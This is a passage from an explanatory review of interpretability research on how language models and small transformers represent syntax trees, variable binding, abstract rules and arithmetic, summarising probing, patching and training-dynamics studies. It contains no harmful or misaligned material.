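The transformers' training data contained pieces of one, two or four symbols, and patterns of up to four pieces. The new symbols appeared only in prompts to repeat a single symbol. Smolensky and colleagues wrote the compiled network's rules for this task and gave every symbol a code in advance, so its perfect scores mainly confirm that the translation works. The researchers also prove that their rule language can express any computation a computer can carry out.

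Unlike a standard transformer, the network has one head per layer and no MLPs, can repeat a block of layers as often as necessary, and passes its whole final state to the next token instead of just the token it has chosen. It is still strong evidence that attention and a residual stream can run a symbolic program exactly. It doesn't show that training would produce such a network, and Smolensky and colleagues state that their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". They suggest looking in trained models for heads whose attention matches each of the program's 29 rules. The transformers they trained have far fewer than 29 layers, so if those networks use similar rules, they must fit several into each layer.

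## Syntactic trees in model representations

Roles such as subject and object describe part of a sentence's structure. Linguists often describe the full structure as a tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) recovered much of this tree from the distances between word vectors in models that had never been given trees in training.

This is a tree for "The dog that chased the cats barks":

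```
barks
└─ dog
   ├─ The
   └─ chased
      ├─ that
      └─ cats
         └─ the
```

Each word except the top one is linked to its governor, the word it depends on. The governor of "cats", for example, is "chased". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" and "barks" are five words apart but one link apart. "Cats" and "barks" are next to each other, but their tree distance is three because the path between them goes through "chased" and "dog".

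### Turning links into distances

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a single matrix *B*, which they train so that for every pair of words in a sentence

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between words *i* and *j*

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the words' vectors at one layer of the model. The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

They found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and the example suggests why. "Chased" is one link from "dog", "that" and "cats", and these three are two links from one another. With ordinary distances, each pair of them would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "chased", which is impossible for three points. Squared distances can match any tree if each link gets its own perpendicular direction:

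| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| barks | (0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0) |
| chased | (1, 1, 0) |
| cats | (1, 1, 1) |

The squared distance from "barks" is 1 for "dog" and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for "cats", as it should be.

To get back from distances to a tree, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words using the smallest total distance. The score is the share of links that match a human annotator's tree. Hewitt and Manning tested the transformer BERT and an older recurrent network, ELMo, on newspaper sentences:

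| Source of the tree | Correct links | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on those word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer is the right baseline because it mixes information between words without having learned any grammar. It already gets three in five links right, so what BERT-large learned is better measured by the 23 points it scores above that. This baseline also addresses much of the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that a probe may learn the task by itself. If *B* could learn to parse from any informative vectors, it should have done so from the untrained layer's.

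A similar matrix recovers each word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. In BERT-large it identified the top word 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the best baseline. The probes needed only 64 to 128 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a fairly small part of the space.

### The type and direction of a link

These distances would be the same for "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore added angles. Their polar probe is also one matrix, but its training has a second aim. If *s* and *s*′ are the differences between the vectors of two linked pairs, then

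cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) ≈ 1 if the links have the same type, and 0 if they don't

All subject links should then point in one direction and all object links in another, at right angles to the first. To classify a new link, the researchers find the type whose average direction is closest to it. Whether the link points along that direction or against it shows which word is the governor.

The two aims can't both hold exactly. In "big red dog", both adjectives are one link from "dog", and both links have the same type. If the links were parallel and equally long, "big" and "red" would land on the same point, although their tree distance is two. In practice, the polar probe recovered unlabelled links about as well as the structural probe did. It correctly identified all three of the link, its type and its direction for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 7B and 60.6% in Mistral 7B. BERT has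 an advantage because each word's vector can draw on the words both before and after it. In the other two models, the vector at "dog" can't contain anything about a later word such as "barks", so the information about their link has to be in the later word's vector.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how well the angles separated links of the same type from links of different types (chance is 50%). The polar probe scored 95% on trained models and 50% on a randomly initialised one. The trained models' raw vectors scored 80% without a probe. One likely reason is that nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, which narrows the possible links.

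Some attention heads each track one type of syntactic link. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a head in BERT that mostly attends from a direct object to its verb, and another that attends from a word like "the" to its noun. Each picked the right word more than 75% of the time. No single head covered the whole tree, so if BERT assembles one, it does so by combining many heads.

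### Long links and nearby nouns

An average over all links can hide large differences between types. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each type of link separately in five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Links to passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", were among the easiest, while links between clauses were among the hardest. In "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", for example, "forgot" depends on "burned". These two types are about equally common, so frequency doesn't explain the gap.

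Two other factors predicted most of the variation. Longer links were harder, and so were link types with a wide variety of governors. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that the second factor reflects how attention works. Most of the heads that Clark and colleagues found attend from a word to its governor, and this is harder if the governors' vectors point in many different directions. None of these patterns appeared in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so they depend on word order in the training data.

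Under the checklist used for variables, a code for "subject" should be the same regardless of which words it links or how far apart they are. These results suggest that the code, or at least the part a linear probe can read, is only partly abstract.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness using sentences constructed to test for it. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut the probes' accuracy on the link between subject and verb by about 40 percentage points once the two were three words apart. When a single phrase with another noun separated subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns.

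This result is less encouraging than the early examples. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, shows four sentences in which BERT-large keeps the subject and verb close even as more nouns come between them. The later work used 80,000 controlled sentences and is much better evidence.

The probes may be at fault, because most links in their training data join neighbouring words, which can lead them to treat words that are close in the sentence as close in the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues also consider that models may encode syntax in a curved space that a single matrix distorts, or may not fully represent it.

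### Grammar without meaning

A probe might also use meaning to link words. Because dogs bark, "dog" and "barks" are likely to be linked in almost any sentence that contains both. To remove such clues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary sentences with invented words. They kept the grammatical endings and function words, much as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky", so each sentence's tree stayed the same.

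They trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense sentences. With one probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, though BERT still beat the best word vectors that don't use context by 20.4 points. The other, the structural probe, did worse. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 on the correlation measure, and GPT-2 fell just below the result of linking each word to the next.

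So the probes had relied partly on meaning, but at least in BERT they could still recover much of the tree without it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the models' knowledge of grammar, because a probe trained on nonsense might have done better. Their test may also be too harsh, because invented words have unfamiliar spellings as well as no meaning, and the spelling alone may cause a model to process the pieces of a word badly. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared real words that were more or less predictable to a model, and found that predictability made little difference to the probes.

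Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also object that trees are too easy to guess when their links have no direction or label. Five words can form only 5³ = 125 such trees, but more than a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 labels. The polar probe's scores are therefore more impressive than the structural probe's, even though they are lower.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* provides newer evidence from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. It averages the vectors of sentences that share a structure, and does the same for sentences that share a meaning. Subtracting the structure average from a sentence's vector strongly affected its similarity to sentences with the same structure, and subtracting the meaning average did the same for meaning. Grammar and meaning therefore seem to be at least partly separate in this model. But the test compares whole sentences and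 doesn't show whether the structural part is a tree.

### Changing the tree

None of this shows that a model uses the tree. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether one does with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if she saw only the boy.

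Researchers ran BERT up to a chosen layer, adjusted the word vectors by gradient descent until the probe gave the tree for one of the two readings of an ambiguous sentence, and then let BERT continue from the adjusted vectors. With a three-layer distance probe, editing layers 6 to 14 toward the tree for "saw both" made plural verbs more likely. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the same method shifted BERT's predictions between adverbs, such as "suddenly", and words such as "she".

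This is good evidence that BERT uses the tree the probe finds. The edits were designed only to change the probe's tree, not BERT's answer, and two trees for the same sentence had different effects. Edits to the words' depths had no consistent effect, so not every disturbance produces these results.

The method failed on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", the model had to identify who was desperate. Its answer depended more on the choice of layer than on the choice of tree. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the syntax that the probe detects.

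A follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), offers another explanation. A model may store syntax in several places, and editing the copy that the probe reads would change nothing if later layers read a different one. To make the probe learn every copy, the follow-up hides a random part of the vector at each step of the probe's training. Edits based on these probes showed that syntax was used in models where earlier probes had found no such use. The failure on questions is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the tree.

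BERT is an old model. For current models, the best causal evidence still comes from McCoy and colleagues, who edited grammatical roles in GPT-OSS and found that its responses changed as expected. However, they edited role and filler codes, not tree distances.

### Good probe scores and good grammar

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found no clear relation between how well a structural probe could find syntactic trees in a model and how good the model's grammar was. One might expect such a relation if models rely on those trees. The study compared 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 67 sets of sentence pairs, such as a pair that differs only in "barks" and "bark", and counted how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The probe's scores explained only about 5% of the variation between models, which could easily be chance.

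The probes did predict how well models matched pronouns like "herself" to the right noun. But a control probe that had learned only similarities between word meanings also predicted performance on one of the grammatical tests, so Agarwal and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single correlation.

Comparing models can't show whether any one of them uses its tree, since two models may have equally clear trees but rely on them to different degrees. Results within each model are stronger evidence. On four difficult tests, the researchers checked whether the probe found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of them, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match.

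*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a training experiment. It adds a component that supplies parse trees to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Structural probes then recovered more of the tree, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and the models got better at judging grammar. The extra training could have improved both separately, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other. Taken together, the evidence in this section suggests that models use some syntactic code that overlaps with what the probes read, but that a probe's score is a poor measure of how well a model uses it.

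### When transformers come to prefer hierarchy

Researchers can also ask which rule a network learns when two rules fit its training data. Suppose a network learns to turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on "The dog that can chase the cats will bark". The first gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that chase the cats will bark?", and the second gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can chase the cats bark?"

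In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks of this kind and continued long after the networks had mastered sentences like those in the training data. Much later, the networks began to follow the hierarchical rule on new kinds of sentence. If the researchers had stopped when training accuracy levelled off, they would have concluded that transformers tend to learn rules based on word order. Networks of medium depth followed the hierarchical rule better than very shallow or very deep ones.

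Besides long training, the training objective and the data affect whether a network learns the hierarchical rule. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that networks trained to predict every next token consistently learned it, while several other training objectives often failed to produce it. By removing parts of a trained network, they also isolated one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed a linear rule based on word order, so both rules can evidently coexist in one model. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis found that training on sentences with deeply embedded clauses favoured the hierarchical rule, while training on simpler sentences favoured the linear rule. When the data mixed both kinds of sentence, some training runs settled on one rule and others never became stable.

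Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose that transformers learn deeper dependencies late because the training signal that reaches an attention score is proportional to the weight the head already puts on that token. If a head has learned to score a common surface pattern 5 higher than the token that matters, that token gets a weight of about *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and hardly any signal. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, the signal for variable names stayed weak at first and then surged. This mechanism could explain a delay while a network is still making mistakes. It fits the results of Murty and colleagues less well, because their networks already got the training sentences right.

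### Trees and constituents

Besides tracking links between words, a parser builds constituents, which are phrases that work as a unit, and applies operations to them. For example, it can move "the dog that chased the cats", replace it with a pronoun, or put it inside a larger phrase. The structural probe compares single words and finds no vector for the whole phrase. The researchers build the tree with a spanning-tree program that runs outside the network.

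A network that encodes each word's depth in the tree could turn statements into questions without representing constituents, even though the right auxiliary comes after the whole subject. In the example, "will" attaches directly to "bark" at the top of the tree, while "can" attaches to "chase", two links further down. Choosing the auxiliary closest to the top gives the right question every time, and the network never has to treat "the dog that can chase the cats" as a unit. Tree-shaped distances and correct questions are therefore both compatible with a mechanism much simpler than a parser. Better evidence for constituents would come from swapping the representation of a whole phrase between two sentences and finding that later layers treat the new phrase as the subject, regardless of its length or wording.

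## What makes these mechanisms form in training

By the time a large language model is trained, its mechanisms have already formed, and retraining it under many different conditions would cost too much. To learn why the mechanisms form, researchers instead train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, as they did with the networks that learned to turn statements into questions. This lets them choose the data and examine the network at any point in training.

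### Following a chain of assignments

Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on longer versions of the three-line program. Each program has 16 assignments and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. This is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps, from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. The lines with k and m are distractors. Equal numbers of programs needed one, two, three and four steps. The network trained on 450,000 programs, and its accuracy on new ones rose in two jumps:

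| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 12% | Answers with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gives the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase works because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. The first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. The researchers also deliberately favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top. At this stage the network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line and about 65% of the time when it was on the second. It did worse on one-step programs, where the answer can be on any line.

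To find the final mechanism, they changed the number at the start of the chain, ran the network again, and patched its internal states into the original run one position at a time. This showed that the number moves along the chain. In a program like the one above, it goes from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and from there to the last line. Heads in the middle layers make these steps, and three heads in the last layer carry the number to the output. One head takes part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the number has much the same form at each link. This is close to the hand-made sketch of how three layers could run the three-line program.

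The network also keeps numbers and variable names in separate subspaces. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. The number subspace had 10 dimensions and the name subspace had 26, matching the number of digits and letters in the task. So the network may just have a direction for each letter, and since every test program used the same 26 letters, we can't tell whether it could handle a variable named with another character, such as ж. The account is also incomplete for four-step programs, which the network answered almost perfectly even though patching could not trace the number past the second link.

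The network kept the first-line shortcut after it developed the general mechanism, though the second-line shortcut faded. When the answer is on the first line, patching the last position at the third of the 12 layers still changes the answer more than 80% of the time, so the number reaches that position well before the chain-following heads have acted. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built the general mechanism on top of its early shortcuts and uses it to override them when they would give the wrong answer.

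### Letters without a fixed meaning

In these programs, 8 always means 8, but Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, used symbols with no fixed meaning. Their tasks use groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the hours on a three-hour clock form a group under addition, where 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 0. Todd and colleagues assigned letters to the elements at random for every text, so k might be 1 in one text and 0 in the next. A text consists of up to 200 facts such as "km = t", and the network has to complete the last one. The embedding of k can't contain its meaning, because k has no meaning outside the text.

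A four-layer transformer learned to answer almost perfectly, even when neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared earlier in the text. It also solved eight-element groups that were not in its training data. Todd and colleagues traced three methods it used.

The simplest mechanism is copying. If "km = t" occurs earlier, one head attends to the t and raises its logit. Patching this head into texts where copying was impossible raised the probability of the copied letter by 91 percentage points on average, and no other head raised it by more than 8. If only "mk = t" occurs, the head copies the t from that, which is correct in groups that work like a clock, where order makes no difference. Some of the training groups describe the symmetries of a triangle, square or pentagon, where order can matter. In those groups, when only the reversed fact occurred, the head favoured the right answer only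 32.5% of the time but favoured the letter it attended to 97% of the time, so it copies the letter whether or not it is correct.

The network also has a mechanism for questions that involve the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If t is the identity, the answer to "tk" is k. One head raises the logits of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the logit of the identity. Todd and colleagues triggered this mechanism artificially by pushing the network's state along a direction that marks identity questions and inserting a false fact implying that the first letter was the identity. The network then answered with the second letter 96.1% of the time, although neither letter was the identity.

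The last method, cancellation, uses the rule that combining an element with different elements must give different results. So if a text about a three-hour clock contains "km = t" and "kt = k", then "kk" can only be m. The network keeps track of which letters belong to the same group and rules out those already used as results in the other facts. Todd and colleagues also tested the network on quasigroups, which obey the cancellation rule but need not obey the other laws of a group. The network got at most half of the unseen facts right overall, but its accuracy reached 100% on texts where cancellation left a single answer. Because it had never trained on quasigroups, this is unusually good evidence of an operation that works on whatever it is given.

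The network was much weaker at chaining facts together, with about 60% accuracy on problems that needed it, and this was the last skill to improve. In every run, the network first learned the punctuation, then which letters belong together, then copying, and then identity and cancellation at about the same time. Putting several groups in each text made the network learn to handle unseen facts sooner, although the texts were harder to predict. This is probably because texts with only one group are more repetitive, so copying is enough more often.

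### Adding numbers and variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) combines variables with numbers whose meaning is fixed. In a typical problem, b is 47, f is 6, and the network has to give b + f, which is 53. Addition is modulo 59, so 42 + 19 gives 2. The network has two layers, each with one attention head, and only the second layer has an MLP.

In the first layer, the number in each assignment copies the name of its variable, and the equals sign at the end copies the two items to be added. In the second layer, the equals sign matches the names, attends to the right numbers and passes them to the MLP, which adds them. This lookup is a modified induction head. The MLP receives nearly the same vector for "b + f" as for "47 + 6", so it doesn't need a separate method for variables. On its own, the addition part got 99.94% of all pairs of numbers right.

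The input to each neuron in this MLP closely matches a sum of two waves:

*h*(*n*, *m*) = cos(2π*kn*/59 + α) + cos(2π*km*/59 + β)

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers to be added, *k* is the neuron's frequency, and α and β shift the waves. Waves suit a clock because they return to their starting point. But a network can use them only if it has learned where each number sits on the clock, and Todd and colleagues' network could not learn this for its letters. Unlike the network that learned arithmetic on familiar numbers, it learned to copy and eliminate, apparently because the data allowed nothing else.

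The network first learned to add plain numbers, by about step 5,000. Its accuracy on problems with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the equals sign began to look up variable names. Exoo and colleagues had also kept certain variables from ever appearing on one side of the plus sign in training. Until some time between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the network often failed when b appeared on the side where it had been withheld. In a second run, the late variable was k. So for thousands of steps the lookup worked for most variables but not for all of them in every position, as a rule over variables would have. By the end, the network was right 99.6% of the time on the withheld positions and 99.4% on pairs of numbers it had never had to add in any form. This required a fair amount of data, including at least about a quarter of all number pairs.

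Exoo and colleagues also offer a reason why addition helps the network learn lookup. They analyse a simplified network in which addition and the first layer's copying already work. Training on problems with one variable then changes the second layer's attention matrix mainly by adding

Σᵥ *We*ᵥ (*We*ᵥ + *p*)ᵀ

where *e*ᵥ is the embedding of variable *v*, *W* is the matrix with which the first layer copies names, and *p* stands for the position of the equals sign. The product of *We*ᵥ with itself makes each name match itself, which is what lookup requires. Because the MLP can already turn the right number into the right answer, attending a little more to that number immediately lowers the error.

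Lookup may also develop late because easier patterns interfere with learning it. Zhao and Du argue that common surface patterns leave too little training signal for deeper links. When they blocked the signal from tokens such as "=" and ";" in a small transformer, it learned to bind variables sooner. When they added noise to the signal for variable names, it learned later. Something similar may happen in ordinary training, since attention updates in Pythia-160M, a small public language model, began to align steadily with links between variables only after about step 20,000.

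### Varied data and the flip rate

Li and Webb tested most directly which conditions produce a symbol-like code. They trained transformers with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small on short ABA and ABB prompts. In "ks ixe ks yi iac", for example, the first three tokens follow ABA, so the next token should be "yi". Their main measure is the flip rate:

1. Average the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call the averages *m*(ABA) and *m*(ABB).
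2. In a new ABA prompt, replace the vector *z* at the third token with *z* − *m*(ABA) + *m*(ABB), in every layer at once. For an ABB prompt, do the reverse.
3. Count how often the network now gives the answer that the other rule requires. This share is the flip rate.

In the example, a flip means the network answers "iac". The averages cover many tokens, so the difference between them contains almost no information about any particular token. A high flip rate therefore means that the network has a code for the rule that is much the same for all tokens, and that its answer depends on this code. These two properties are the first and last items on the checklist for variables.

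Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens), 5% (100 tokens) | near 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% (all) | 98% (none) |

The first row is the least informative because networks trained on very few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, without learning any general solution. In the third row, the ten rules were patterns of five items, such as ABCBA, so the prompts became longer as well as more varied.

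The networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens had low flip rates even though they solved new prompts. One possible reason is that 50 tokens allow only 2 × 50 × 49 = 4,900 different ABA and ABB examples, so a network could memorise which rule each one follows, much like the table with 6,500 rows. With 10,000 tokens there are nearly 200 million examples, and comparing tokens becomes much easier than memorising them.

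The last row concerns what Li and Webb call role-token bias. At 100% bias, half of the tokens only play A in training and the other half only play B. The network can then identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. At every level of bias, the networks were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. Li and Webb then tested them with the tokens' roles reversed. The networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 and full bias. With larger vocabularies, they succeeded at every level of bias, presumably because learning the role of each of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them.

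Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, so a small vocabulary delayed the symbol-like code but did not prevent it. With 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as long as learning to answer correctly.

A much smaller transformer, with about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, did not show this delay. It took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96.2% when it did, with the same 50 tokens. Li and Webb think that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. If so, variety matters only when there is too much of it for the network to memorise. This would also explain why the networks of Gibson and colleagues memorised their tables when there were few of them and formed induction heads when there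 were many.

Li and Webb found a similar pattern in prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall" and the natural solution is a binding ID. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. Full role bias, where some tokens are always names and others always attributes, lowered the rate only to 44%. This limited drop is favorable for language models, because "Alice" is nearly always a name in ordinary text.

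### Networks without attention

If varied data is enough, the transformer's design may matter less than it seems. Li and Webb trained three altered transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000:

- One had separate MLP weights for each position, and its flip rate was 100%.
- One used a single matrix for queries, keys and value vectors, so its heads could not separate where they look from what they carry as ordinary heads do. Its flip rate was also 100%.
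- One replaced the dot product in attention with a small MLP, and its flip rate averaged about 90%.

They then tested a plain MLP, which has no attention and received all the embeddings joined end to end. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Role bias lowered this rate, as it had the transformer's, and a large vocabulary again let the model succeed on the reversed-role test. The transformer's only clear advantage was that it learned the task faster, in about 20,000 steps compared with about 40,000 for the MLP.

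This seems to contradict the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols. Part of the explanation is that Li and Webb's test prompts contained no new tokens, only new combinations of the training vocabulary. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) also object to the proof's assumption that each symbol has a separate input in each position, so that C in first place and C in second place have nothing in common. If the network uses embeddings, as is normal, C has the same vector in both places and the proof no longer applies. Tong and Pehlevan trained an MLP with embeddings on such a task, and it did generalise to unseen symbols.

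Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show how an MLP can do this with only four hidden neurons. Let *s* be the operation of adding up all the numbers in a vector. To judge whether *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the same, the network computes

*f* = |*s*(*z*₁ + *z*₂)| − ρ|*s*(*z*₁ − *z*₂)|

and answers "same" if *f* is positive. For two copies of (1, 2), the second term is zero and *f* is 6. For (1, 2) and (3, −1), with ρ = 10, *f* is 5 − 10 = −5. Nothing here depends on having seen the vectors before. The method fails when two different vectors happen to have similar sums, but for random vectors it recognises a difference with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ is 10.

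Training produced weights of this kind only when it substantially changed the networks' internal representations. Networks whose representations stayed close to their random starting point needed far more training symbols, and more still when the embeddings were longer. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore learn different solutions, depending on settings such as the scale of their outputs.

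In these tasks, varied data matters more than attention for producing a symbol-like code. Attention can still be important in other settings. Li and Webb's prompts for the MLP were only five tokens long. When networks had to infer a numerical relation from examples, Tong and Pehlevan's plain MLPs stopped learning once there were more than 26 examples, while transformers kept working.

The flip rate is also a less specific test in an MLP than in a transformer. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed only the vector at the third token. An MLP has no separate vector for each token, so they had to change its whole internal state. A flip still shows that the state contains a common code for the rule, but it doesn't show where the network computes that code or how it uses the code to pick out a token. Li and Webb don't answer these questions. Tong and Pehlevan's neurons could explain how the MLP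 compares tokens, but they only output "same" or "different", which doesn't explain how it picks one out.

### A different way to apply the rule

Li and Webb's transformers had symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds of head found in large language models, so they must apply the rule in another way. The network seems to store the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position, one for A and one for B. Over the next layers, it rotates these subspaces if the rule is ABA and leaves them unchanged if it is ABB, so that the right token ends up where the output matrix reads it.

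Li and Webb found evidence for this by training a probe to tell which of two tokens was the answer. They trained it on prompts with one rule and tested it on prompts with the other. In the first five layers, the probe always chose by the token's role, which now gave the wrong answer. In the last five, it always picked the right answer. This is consistent with a rotation in the layers between, although nobody has yet reversed the rotation to see whether the answer changes.

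Either way of applying the rule could produce a flip rate of 100%, so the flip rate doesn't distinguish between them. These experiments best explain how a network comes to represent a rule independently of the tokens. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of head form only when training includes a greater variety of rules or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this. They trained their networks on a single task with at most ten rules, while a language model learns thousands of tasks at once from text in which some words are millions of times more common than others.

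## Shortcuts that work beside the symbol-like mechanisms

The small networks in the last section often learned a shortcut before a rule, and some kept both. Large language models also contain many mechanisms that produce correct answers from patterns in particular numbers or words. Some of these can shift the model's answer away from the one a rule would give.

Addition is the best-studied case. The rule for *a* + *b* is the same for any two numbers, so one might expect a model that adds well to have an operation over two variables. Many models can add two-digit numbers in a single pass, without writing out steps, and researchers have traced how several of them do it.

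### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as one token. When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where MLPs from about the middle layer onwards then produce the answer.

The copying resembles the lookups described earlier, but the calculation is less orderly. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of them, account for most of the model's performance. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, to a certain remainder, or to two equal numbers. Leaving out contributions from elsewhere, the logit of a possible answer *r* is

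logit(*r*) = Σ *h*ₙ(*a*, *b*) *v*ₙ(*r*)

where *h*ₙ is how strongly neuron *n* responds to the problem and *v*ₙ(*r*) is how much it favours *r*. Suppose that one neuron favours 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 then get both pushes, and a third neuron may be enough to single out 158. No neuron has to work out the answer by itself.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

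At least as many heuristics applied when Llama got a problem wrong as when it got one right, but they boosted the correct number slightly less, which is not how an exact rule would fail.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and arrived at a much tidier account. They found that a model's vector for a number *a* is close to

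helix(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix that places these nine numbers in the residual stream. The first entry grows with the number, and each period adds a circle, much like the waves in the small network that Exoo and colleagues trained.

On the circle with period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144. The number at 144 degrees is 4, the last digit of 6 + 8. The other circles work the same way, and together they determine the full sum, 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm.

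In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a token. Patching in the fitted helix for the first number shifted the output by 7.21 logits towards the right answer, while patching in the model's actual state shifted it by 8.34, so the fitted helix captures most of what the model uses.

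Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that models use an identity such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

and they allow that the Clock may be only one method among several. Their three models also differed a lot in accuracy, from 77.2% for Pythia 6.9B to 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Exact rotation followed by an exact readout would score 100%.

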